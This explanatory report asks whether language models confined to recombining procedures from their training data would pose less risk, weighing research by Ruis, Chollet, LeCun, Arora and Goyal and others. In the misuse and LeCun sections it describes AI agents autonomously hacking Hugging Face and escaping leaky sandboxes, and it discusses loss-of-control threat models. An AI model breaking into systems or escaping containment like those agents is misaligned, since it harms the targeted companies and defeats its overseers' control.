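# Would AI Limited to Procedures from Its Training Data Be Less Dangerous?

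## The argument and three versions of the limit

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. The models get their abilities from training, mostly on text that people wrote. Some researchers find this reassuring because, if a model can only apply and recombine procedures present in its training data (the training-data limit), it should not be able to develop a dangerous new ability or strategy. Others reply that recombination is enough for serious harm, or that current systems have already passed the limit. Part of the disagreement comes from people using "procedure", "new" and "dangerous" in different senses.

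### How a language model learns

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers usually train a model, starting with pre-training. In this stage, the model predicts each next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

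Developers don't program rules for grammar or algebra into a language model. The model learns whatever helps it predict text, which turns out to be a lot. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, gives the example of a story in which someone takes a key from an open chest that held nothing else. To predict the next sentence well, a model has to register that the chest is now empty. Otherwise, it might predict that someone takes an apple out of it.

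Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the model by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, and the attempts that score well become more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from a checker, which is anything that tests whether a result works, such as a running program or a proof assistant (software that verifies mathematical proofs).

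In pre-training, a model learns to imitate the text it is given. In reinforcement learning with a checker, it generates its own attempts, and the checker can reward one that appears in no document. So an argument about the limits of what a model can learn from predicting human text doesn't automatically apply to a model that has also been trained this way.

### What a procedure is

A procedure is a repeatable way of doing a kind of task, such as solving a linear equation or testing a program for a flaw. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for procedures in the training data. They gave two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion, 40 factual questions each (such as "What is the tallest mountain in the world?") and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered school mathematics,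 including two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations to solve for x. For every question, they ranked 5 million pre-training documents by how much each one contributed to the model's answer.

The direct way to measure that contribution would be to add or remove the document, retrain the model and see what changes, which is hopeless for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated it instead, with a formula from robust statistics:

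influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for the log-probability the model assigns to its answer, and L(x, θ) for the model's prediction error on document x. The term ∇L describes how training on x would change the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts that change for the curvature of the overall training error, and ∇f converts the result into a change in the answer's log-probability. A score of 1 means that including the document raises the answer's log-probability by about 1. H is too big to compute for models of this size, so the team approximated it. To check the scores, they removed high-scoring documents from one model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

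For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The documents that ranked high for reasoning questions instead showed how to do that kind of problem, such as a JavaScript function that computes a slope as (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Documents that gave the slope calculation in code or mathematics reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

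A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others. For one pair of questions that took the same steps with different numbers, the influence scores of all 5 million documents correlated at 0.89. The average correlation between factual questions was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. This is roughly what one would expect if the model had learned a method and applied it to new numbers.

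The study examined only a small sample of the pre-training data, so the models could in principle be copying from rare pages outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and these had little influence. Layout explains some of the correlation, since a pair of questions on the same task with different formatting had a correlation of 0.55. The study also left out fine-tuning. In a plain-language companion piece, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) say they saw no sign of transfer from one kind of reasoning to another, such as from linear equations to slopes. Ruis had started the project expecting to find retrieval.

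Later work covers other stages. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* applies the same family of methods to post-training, tracing mathematical and coding ability to individual examples. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a store of written procedures, extracted from earlier solutions, that a model consults while it works. The store improved several models' performance in mathematics, science and coding, and a larger store helped more. Such a system can keep acquiring procedures after training ends, so "present in the training data" is a less clear boundary than it sounds.

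### The argument, step by step

Written out, the reassuring argument has three premises:

1. Language models only apply and recombine procedures they learned in training.
2. Severe harm needs abilities or strategies beyond those procedures.
3. People can know in advance what lies within the limit, and can control it.

So the risk of severe harm from language models is limited.

Given premise 1, either premise 2 or premise 3 would be enough to support the conclusion. If severe harm requires something no model has, models won't supply it. If everything a model can do is known and controllable, it matters much less how harmful some of it might be. A critic who accepts premise 1 therefore has to refute both 2 and 3.

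Proponents don't always separate the two routes. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), which announces research done jointly with the Technical University of Darmstadt, relies mainly on premise 3. It argues that models remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" because they cannot master new skills without explicit instruction.

### What "nothing new" could mean

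Premise 1 is false on its weakest reading. The blogger Andy Masley asked the chatbot Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington restaurant prices, would pay for the renovation of the city's Union Station, and Claude answered about half a billion. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and this looks like a case of it, because Claude gave sources for the prices, the sum seems right, and very probably nobody had held that belief before. Masley notes that two web searches would have worked as well. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) makes the same point with a calculator, which someone can use to learn that 127,763 × 44,554 = 5,692,352,702. New knowledge in this sense is easy to produce, so anyone who denies that AI can produce something new must have a stronger sense in mind.

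Masley guesses that people mean AI can't invent new concepts. It is hard to picture a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them. But a commenter on Masley's post questions whether people invent concepts without such hints either, since Einstein built on earlier ideas and negative numbers developed bit by bit over a long time.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity moves through a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed, and transformational creativity changes the rules. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) lists relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational. One test for this kind of creativity comes from Demis Hassabis,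 who leads the AI company Google DeepMind. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with Manyika, he suggests training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

A system could fail that test and still surprise people. In a game against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that lay outside human strategy. It was a legal move in an old game, so it counts as exploratory. This matters for premise 3, because people who know all the rules and pieces may still not know what a search will turn up.

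### Three versions, one puzzle

The training-data limit comes in stricter and looser versions, and a counting puzzle helps to tell them apart. The task is to count the five-letter strings of a, b and c in which no letter appears more than four times. One method is to go case by case. The five letters can split 4-1, 3-2, 3-1-1 or 2-2-1, which gives 30, 60, 60 and 90 strings, or 240 in total. A shorter method is to count every string (3⁵ = 243) and subtract the three that repeat a single letter. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar puzzle to test whether a model trained on the case-by-case method will switch to the shorter one.

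Suppose nobody has ever published a puzzle like it. Under the **retrieval limit**, the strictest version, a model can only reproduce or blend close matches to what it has seen, so it can't solve the puzzle except by luck. Even if the puzzle did appear in the training data, the model would get a slightly changed version wrong. If the maximum were three appearances instead of four, the right answer would be 210, but the nearest match would still give 240. The results of Ruis and colleagues count against this version of the limit, at least for simple mathematics.

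Under the **composition limit**, a model can combine learned procedures freely but cannot invent a new one. It has seen people split a number into parts, count the orderings of each split and add up the totals, so it can chain these steps to solve the new puzzle and get 240. It can't find the shortcut of counting everything and subtracting the unwanted cases if no text it trained on ever did this. (Real training data is full of that trick, so the example assumes it has been removed.) For five letters the loss is trivial. For strings of fifty letters in which no letter appears more than forty-nine times, the slow method has 233 cases, while the shortcut still takes one line.

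The composition limit is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as one procedure. Even the shortcut combines several steps: counting all the strings, counting the few bad ones, and subtracting. Any method can be divided into elementary steps that every model has seen, and if each of those steps counts as a procedure, the limit excludes nothing. Anyone who relies on this version needs to specify how large a procedure is.

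Nolfi proposes the loosest version, the **human-ability limit**, on which a model cannot gain kinds of ability that the writers of its training text lacked. Because language is a human product, the reasoning goes, understanding it should take only human abilities. A model under this limit could discover the subtraction shortcut with no example of it, since people can notice such shortcuts. Nolfi contrasts language models with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies no human knew, and argues that language models differ because they do not learn by trial and error. This argument, written in 2023, is about learning from text and doesn't apply to a model that has since gone through reinforcement learning with a checker.

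Nolfi also says that the human-ability limit doesn't settle whether a model is safe. A model could combine the skills of many people and take in very long texts without losing track, and so outperform any individual. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that merely automating existing human abilities, and running them at much greater speed and scale, could have results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

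The three versions are nested, so a model that obeys the retrieval limit also obeys the other two, but a model that obeys either of those may not obey the retrieval limit. Stricter versions would give more support to premises 2 and 3, but are less plausible as descriptions of a real system. Evidence for the human-ability limit doesn't support a conclusion that follows only from the retrieval limit.

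### Misuse, loss of control and accident

"Severe harm" also covers different things, and the argument could work for one and fail for another.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help, for instance by attacking critical infrastructure. The person supplies the aim and perhaps some of the ideas, so the model doesn't have to be inventive. The danger depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already had. Premise 2 looks weakest here, and the University of Bath announcement acknowledges that people can still misuse the technology.

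Loss of control is harm from a system that its operators cannot stop and that pursues aims they did not intend. It overlaps with what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Premise 2 is more plausible here, since the model would have to get past its operators without a human accomplice. That doesn't settle whether it would need a strategy that people haven't already written down.

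In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and the system does not know that it is causing any. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid and, unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. This requires no new ability, so premise 2 doesn't help here. A narrow repertoire might even raise the risk in situations different in kind from those in training (out of distribution), because the model may apply a familiar procedure where it doesn't fit. Shah and colleagues nonetheless expect severe harm from such mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment because, they argue, testing and other ordinary safety engineering already work well when there is no adversary.

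## The case that the limit keeps AI safe

The best-known version of the reassuring argument grew out of a dispute over emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones have. Some researchers had reported that these abilities appear abruptly as models grow. If so, nobody could predict a larger model's abilities from today's models, and it might gain a hazardous one, such as planning, without warning. In August 2024, a team led by Iryna Gurevych at the Technical University of Darmstadt, with Harish Tayyar Madabushi at the University of Bath, published a study that gave a more mundane explanation for these abilities.

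### Abilities that need instructions

The explanation is in-context learning, in which a model does a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) illustrates it with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model answers 12 because the answer in each example is one higher than the ordinary sum.

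In the 2024 experiments, models that had only been pre-trained could not solve the test tasks unless the prompt contained examples. Models that developers had also fine-tuned to follow instructions could solve some tasks without examples, but these overlapped significantly with the tasks that models solved with them. The team inferred that the same mechanism was behind both, and that fine-tuning mostly saves the user from writing examples. In-context learning gets stronger as models grow, and when it becomes strong enough for a particular task, the model appears to have suddenly gained a new ability.

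Models can answer questions about social situations without specific training. Earlier researchers attributed this to the models "knowing" about social situations. According to the University of Bath, a combination of instruction-following, memory and skill with language explains both this ability and the models' failures. Tayyar Madabushi concluded that the fear of a model doing something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous" was not valid.

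The experiments address premise 1, that models only apply and recombine procedures they learned in training. To conclude that this limit makes AI safe, the researchers also need premise 3, that people can know in advance what lies within the limit and can control it. In *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*, Tayyar Madabushi connects the two premises by arguing that a model that completes tasks from examples needs explicit and clear instructions for anything beyond the most obvious cases, and so has no autonomy.

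It isn't clear that this follows. Explaining an ability after it has appeared is different from predicting it. If in-context learning becomes strong enough for a given task at a given model size, somebody still has to find out which task and which size. An instruction can also specify a goal without specifying how to reach it. If someone explicitly tells an AI agent to break into a company's network, the agent is under control in the sense that it is doing what a person asked, but the developer and the company have no control over it.

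The two universities also made claims of different strength about the same study. Bath said that language models pose no existential threat. TU Darmstadt's *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all* (2024) has a "yet" in its title and quotes Gurevych saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". Gurevych claims that the evidence doesn't support the supposed emergence of complex thinking, which is weaker than claiming that complex thinking can't emerge. But heise's *Study* reports that the team assumed the finding would hold for every model that is prone to hallucination (fluent but false output) or that needs careful prompting.

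Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues went further in the 2025 paper. They propose that models work by context-directed extrapolation, in which the prompt steers a model to the relevant patterns from training and the model extends those patterns to the case at hand. They reject the view that models are "stochastic parrots", which merely emit the most likely next word, since the most likely thing to follow "8 + 3 =" is 11. They also reject the view that models reason as people do.

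Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe the limit using a scale of mental processes from education research, which starts with *remember*, *understand* and *apply*, and they place models at *understand*. A student who understands parts of speech can explain what a verb is and pick out familiar ones, while a linguist who applies the same knowledge can work out the parts of speech in a language nobody has described. The researchers cite a test in which children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82 at spotting a social blunder in a short story, while the best models scored 0.4. They also cite a planning test with coloured blocks, where people solved 78% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 35.6%. When the experimenters replaced words like "blue block" with unrelated ones but kept the structure of the problems, models solved none without an example and 2% with one.

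That last result is good evidence that those models relied heavily on familiar wording. It is weaker evidence of a fixed ceiling, because the scores come from systems that developers have long since replaced. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that the shortcomings persist in two early "reasoning" models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which developers trained to write out long chains of steps. They also say that their account leaves out some aspects of AI, including agents. This is a large exception for a safety argument, because agents are the systems that act.

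### Models as fitted curves

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, had designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure how well a person or machine copes with novelty. In June 2024 he gave the podcast host Sean Carroll a more geometrical account of language models.

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where things with related meanings lie close together. Training fits a smooth surface to these points. Chollet compares the surface to a napkin, though it has far more dimensions than a napkin does. The surface has to represent far more text than it could store word for word, so it ends up encoding reusable transformations, such as turning a paragraph into verse. These count as procedures in this report, and Chollet thinks a model holds millions of them.

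What the model can do with them, on this account, is interpolate. To interpolate between points x₁, …, xₙ is to take a weighted average,

λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the points' convex hull. If the only points are 0 and 10, averaging can give 7 but never 11. A model can likewise merge "talk like a pirate" with "talk like Shakespeare" and produce a Shakespearean pirate that appears nowhere in its training data. It can't produce something outside the region that its training data marks out.

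This puts Chollet's 2024 view somewhere between the retrieval limit and the composition limit. A model fetches whole rule sets, not just answers, and applies them to new numbers, which fits what Ruis and colleagues found for school mathematics. But Chollet also thought that models were bad at chaining procedures together. He gives the example of an old riddle that asks whether a kilogram of steel or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. When early versions of GPT-4 were asked about one kilogram of steel and *two* of feathers, they would still answer that the two weigh the same. Developers fixed this by training on the new pattern, but Chollet says such fixes only handle one kind of query at a time. He compares the model to a student who has crammed past exams and fails as soon as the teacher sets an original problem.

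If Chollet was right, a language model on its own could not invent an attack or a weapon that lay outside its training data. But his view also creates a problem for premise 3. Chollet says models often seem creative because nobody has seen everything they trained on. Someone who had would never be surprised. No such person exists, so an interpolating model can still do things that nobody who uses or supervises it predicted.

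He also described a way AI might get past the limit. He told Carroll that novelty requires search, a process that generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Engineers had used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines designs and selects the fittest, to find a radio antenna unlike any existing one. He thought a language model joined to a search system might also be able to invent things. His premise 1 therefore covers only language models by themselves, and a safety case built on it gives little reason to think a model is safe when it proposes solutions to a checker thousands of times over.

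When asked about AI taking over the world, Chollet gave two reasons not to worry. He said that nothing that existed then would lead to general intelligence, and that intelligence would not come with goals of its own. Only the first reason concerns the training-data limit, and it is less reassuring than it sounds, because he said in the same conversation that the missing idea could turn up the following year and that nobody could predict when.

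### LeCun: a situation for every lesson

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs AMI Labs, a company trying to build a different kind of system. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that developers must train a language model for every situation it may encounter. They can fine-tune it on common questions, but the number of possible questions is infinite, so many rare ones will always be left out. On those, a system that had seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid.

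LeCun thinks people escape this problem because they have a world model. Given the state of things now and an action one might take, a world model predicts the state that results:

(state at time t, action) → state at time t + 1

A planner with a world model can start from a goal and search for a sequence of actions that reaches it, even in a situation it has never met. LeCun says a pure language model has no such search. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions.

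LeCun's claim, like Chollet's, applies only to pure language models. He acknowledges that in some systems the language model now writes many candidate answers and a second network rates them, and that a system can check its own output when that output is a program or a proof. He calls this a primitive form of search and says that such systems are no longer pure language models.

LeCun's opinion of the danger has barely changed in three years. In a 2023 interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he said that current systems posed no existential risk and compared AI to the jet engine, which took decades of careful engineering to make safe. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Forlini asked him about a series of incidents that included OpenAI agents autonomously hacking Hugging Face, a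 company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. LeCun replied that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, which he called leaky and badly designed. He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

This defends a weaker version of premise 3 than the argument needs. Even if people could have contained the agents, they may not contain the next ones, and one of the world's leading AI companies had just failed to contain these. If LeCun is right that the agents only followed instructions, the episode also shows that a system can break into another company without departing from what its operators asked.

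LeCun's two positions are also in tension over fine-tuning. At a Seoul event in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). But he also argues that fine-tuning never reaches the long tail of unusual prompts. If that makes correct answers unreliable, it should make refusals unreliable too, especially since someone who wants a dangerous answer has reason to search for unusual prompts. Nolfi similarly argues that fine-tuning cannot guarantee good behaviour in every situation and may in principle be vulnerable to hostile prompts.

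LeCun's more ambitious remedy is to hard-wire objectives into future systems so that they cannot produce an output that violates those objectives. That would support premise 3, but only for systems that don't exist yet.

### Conjecture and induction

Another defence of premise 1 starts from the philosophy of science. The philosopher Karl Popper denied that people reach theories by induction, or generalising from observations. He held that a theory starts as a guess that goes beyond the observations, which scientists then try to refute. Beak measurements don't contain the idea of natural selection, so Darwin had to conjecture it. The physicist David Deutsch has built on Popper's view, arguing that an open-ended ability to create explanations sets people apart.

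Applied to language models, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. New explanations come from conjecture, and cannot be extracted from data.
2. Training a language model consists of extracting patterns from data.
3. So training, at whatever scale, doesn't give a model the ability to create new explanations.
4. Building a machine with that ability would take a philosophical breakthrough in understanding how people do it.

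Step 2 describes pre-training well enough. It fits reinforcement learning with a checker less well, because the model makes attempts and the checker rejects the bad ones, which looks much like conjecture and refutation. Popper likened the growth of knowledge to natural selection, so a follower of his can't object simply that the guesses come from a mechanical process. They can still object that human writing shapes the model's guesses, or that people chose the problem and wrote the test. Those objections have some force, since deciding which problem is worth solving is a big part of science. It is less obvious that they matter for safety, because a person with bad intentions can choose the problem.

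The argument also takes premise 2 for granted. Even if models can't create explanations, severe harm would be out of their reach only if it required a new explanation. Some harm doesn't, as when a burglar picks a lock using known methods.

Popper also argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Some of Deutsch's followers use this argument against forecasts of superintelligent AI, but it applies equally to the forecast that no such AI is coming. If step 4 is right and everything depends on an idea that nobody has had, then by Popper's argument nobody can say that the idea is far away.

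Deutsch's followers also argue that an AI without the limit, if one arrives, need not be feared. They say a machine that could create explanations would be a person, and its moral understanding would grow along with the rest of its knowledge. This argument relies on the disputed assumption that whoever understands why something is wrong will be moved not to do it.

### Knowing when a step is done

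Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that a language model could not carry out a harmful plan even if it somehow formed one. Aunt Edna stands for an ordinary person whom the news has frightened. Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, puts the argument as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that some entity E can cause harm by its own decision:

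1. E has to devise a plan P to achieve its goal G.
2. The plan breaks down into subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
3. Before moving on to g₂, E has to know that it has accomplished g₁.
4. To know this, E has to know what is true now that was not true before.
5. But a language model cannot decide what is true. So E, if it is a language model, cannot cause harm in this way.

Saba has described a real difficulty. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished step three will get step four wrong, and language models do state falsehoods confidently. But "know" is too strong a word, because step 3 strictly requires only a signal that is usually right. A thermostat has no beliefs in any sense Saba would accept, yet it reliably switches the heating off when the room reaches 20 degrees. Saba describes language models as passive, and one that only predicts text does lack such a signal, but an agent that can run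 a command and read the result gets one every time.

Steps 1 to 5 would also apply to harmless plans, so if they were sound, no language model could complete any plan whose steps depend on one another, including a long programming task. Agents now do such work routinely, and the break-in at Hugging Face that Forlini describes was presumably a plan with subgoals too.

Saba's second argument is that an entity can choose to be dangerous only if it has beliefs, desires and intentions, and that statistical predictors have none. This argument is about what counts as a decision. It does not settle whether a machine with none of the three could still do damage.

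### A limit without the reassurance

Nolfi, who proposed the human-ability limit, doesn't find it reassuring, partly because "predictable" can refer to two different things. Nolfi expects the limit to bound the full set of abilities that language models could ever acquire, but is much less confident about predicting which of those abilities a particular model will have. Developers can forecast a model's overall prediction error because it falls along a regular curve as they add data, computing power and weights. They can't necessarily tell from that curve which specific abilities the model will gain. Premise 3 depends on predicting a particular model's abilities, because someone deciding whether to release a model has to know what that model can do.

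Imitation doesn't cap performance either. Nolfi describes how researchers trained a single network to play many Atari video games by copying players that had each specialised in one game. The network beat some of these players at their own games, apparently because skills from one game helped with another. Humans can deceive people and plan attacks, so a model could stay within Nolfi's limit and still be able to do both.

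### Forecasts that have failed

Some of these researchers' 2024 predictions were wrong. The University of Bath reported that larger models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Chollet told Carroll that language models had plateaued the previous year because developers had run out of text, and that GPT-5 would probably appear at the end of 2024 and be a big disappointment. He also doubted that language models would have much impact on science. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was far better than GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that today's AI reproduces existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software development.

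This weakens premise 1 as a description of current systems, but it doesn't refute the whole argument. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning and from letting models work through long chains of reasoning, and both Chollet and LeCun had already said that adding search could change things. Chollet revised his account in December 2024, after an OpenAI reasoning model did well on the ARC puzzles. A model might also reason well and still be predictable and easy to control, in which case premise 3 would be enough to support the conclusion without premise 1.

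Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues defend premise 1 even for reasoning models. They cite research in which *incorrect* chains of reasoning still improved a model's answers, which suggests to them that the chain steers the model towards useful patterns from training and that nothing fundamental has changed. The risk is that this reply could explain any result, since one can always say that a model had the relevant patterns if it succeeds and lacked them if it fails. To their credit, they propose testing models on altered versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base 9, where memorised patterns should mislead. Without such a test, the claim that a model "only extrapolates" doesn't rule out anything it might do next.

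### What the sceptics grant

None of these researchers says language models are harmless in human hands. Gurevych wants more research on their use to generate fake news, and the Bath announcement also mentions fraud. Tayyar Madabushi writes that bad actors can now produce fake news in perfect English at almost no cost, and that the resulting threat to democracies "cannot be overstated". LeCun told TIME in 2023 that there would be some nefarious uses, as with the printing press, but that the benefits were overwhelming. He also said that nobody had yet seen mass disinformation, cyberattacks or pathogen design from openly available models. Saba excludes misuse by defining danger as something that only an intelligent entity can pose through its own decisions.

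So they defend only the conclusion that a language model won't turn on humanity by itself. Premise 2, that severe harm needs abilities or strategies beyond the learned procedures, is much broader, and hardly any of them argue that it holds for misuse. Tayyar Madabushi's remark about democracy nearly contradicts it, unless a grave threat to democratic government doesn't count as severe harm.

Chollet made a concession that may matter more. He told Carroll that language models do little for people who are already excellent, but are very good at making people with no skill capable of a mediocre result. He meant this as a reason not to expect much scientific progress from them. But for someone who wants to do harm and lacks the skill, mediocre ability could be enough to make the harm possible.

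## The case that recombination is enough to cause harm

Chollet's remark about mediocre ability suggests another way to attack the reassuring argument. A critic can accept premise 1, that models only apply and recombine procedures they learned in training, and deny premise 2, that severe harm needs anything more. The critic's case goes roughly like this:

1. People have already written down many of the procedures that harmful acts require.
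2. These acts are rare mostly because few people have the skill and time to carry them out, and very few of those people want to.
3. A language model can supply the skill, along with patience and speed, and one person can run many copies of it.
4. So a model can make severe harm more likely without inventing anything.

Step 2 is most plausible for harms that take a lot of labour. A fraudster who wants to hold ten thousand conversations at once has to hire people, who cost money and may go to the police. Step 3 is less obvious, because a harmful plan seldom appears complete in one document. A model under the composition limit would have to assemble it from parts, so step 3 depends on how well models handle combinations that were not in their training data.

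### Counting the combinations

Researchers who study this call the parts skills, meaning small procedures such as using a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. The number of different sets of four is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 41,417,124,750

If a model's training text includes examples of a billion of these sets in use, it covers about 2.4% of them. There are about 8.25 trillion sets of five, and a billion examples would cover 0.012% of those.

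The billion is only a guess, and it may be too low, since a text that uses 20 skills contains 4,845 different sets of four. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and no collection of text could contain more than a tiny fraction of those.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, concluded that a model competent at even 10% of the possible sets must have become competent at some it never saw. In the example with sets of four, 10% is 4.1 billion sets, so at least 3.1 billion of them have no example in the training text. The reasoning resembles the linguist Noam Chomsky's point that children use language in combinations nobody has taught them. Arora and Goyal mention the view that safety concerns are overblown because everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text, and their count is a reply to it. They don't argue that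 models are dangerous, which would take further steps.

The count also doesn't show that models can combine skills, only that a model which does so widely must be going beyond its examples. Arora and Goyal's explanation of why models should be able to do it starts from an empirical law for prediction error:

L(N, D) = A + B/N^0.34 + C/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and A, B and C are constants. No model's error can fall below A, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The excess error above A roughly halves each time N and D both grow tenfold.

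Arora and Goyal assume that a model's excess error in predicting text corresponds to failures of understanding. For example, a reader of "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" knows that "they" are the councilmen. A model that gets this wrong will make avoidable mistakes in predicting the text that follows. They also assume that each piece of text draws on a few skills chosen at random. The model's remaining mistakes then can't all be concentrated in a few combinations of skills, and competence at sets of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

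In a simplified version, a model that misapplies each skill 10% of the time gets two right together 81% of the time. If the error rate falls to 5%, it gets four right together 81% of the time. So a tenfold increase in scale roughly doubles the number of skills a model can combine.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that text mixes skills at random. Real text mixes them unevenly. Few documents involve both contract law and cake decorating, for example. The theory is therefore least reliable for rare combinations, and an unusual attack might well be one.

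### Testing whether models combine skills

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tested the idea directly. They listed 101 language skills that appear on Wikipedia, so that every model would have seen them in training, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. They picked a few skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short text that used all of them. For example, they asked for a passage on duelling with a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who calls victory as certain as an object falling to the ground and says only uneven terrain could cause a defeat.

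GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of requests with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six, counting the best of three attempts each time. Most other models struggled with three. A harder version of the test left out the most common skills and gave no credit when a model simply named a skill in its text. GPT-4's success rate fell to 12% for five skills and 8% for six.

To estimate how many of these successes were new combinations, the team calculated an upper bound on the share of combinations that could have appeared in training:

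p_s^k × p_t × L

Here p_s is the average frequency of a skill, k is the number of skills, p_t is the average frequency of a topic and L is the number of sentences in the training text. With the paper's estimates, the bound is about 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. GPT-4 succeeded on 8% of the six-skill requests, so nearly all of those successes must have used combinations absent from its training text. The same must be true of at least two in five of its successes on the five-skill requests.

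The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the team checked only for pairs, and it takes their frequencies from a public collection of text rather than GPT-4's own training data. Still, the margin for six skills is about eightyfold, so the estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Yu and colleagues saw early signs that fine-tuning on such texts improves scores, and *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) followed this up by testing combinations of skills that the fine-tuning had left out.

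This is good evidence against the retrieval limit and fits the composition limit well. It is weaker evidence about harm, because three sentences about a duel require several skills at once, while a harmful project may require hundreds of steps in order, each depending on the last.

### Most combinations are useless

Nearly all of the 41 billion sets are useless. Knowing how to whistle, prune roses, file a tax return and open a chess game, for example, doesn't give someone a plan. A large number of combinations is dangerous only if there is a way to find the few that work.

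If one set in a million would help an attacker, about 41,000 sets would be useful, but someone picking at random would have to try a million, on average, to find each one. At an hour per try, that would take a person 500 years of full-time work. A computer that tries one set every second would take less than twelve days, and a thousand such computers would take about 17 minutes.

So the number of combinations matters less than how hard each one is to test. An attacker can test an attack on software by running it, while a biological experiment takes materials, a laboratory and days or weeks of waiting. Premise 2 should therefore be weakest where combinations are easy to test.

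People and models both use what they know to narrow the search. A model has learned which skills tend to go together, so it can skip most combinations that make no sense. But this steers it toward familiar combinations, which defenders are also more likely to have thought of.

### What people have made from public material

In a few historical cases, people have assembled something important from published parts. The clearest is from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers constrict. Swanson had compared 25 articles on how fish oil in the diet changes the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. No citations connected the two groups of articles, and nobody had published the obvious conclusion.

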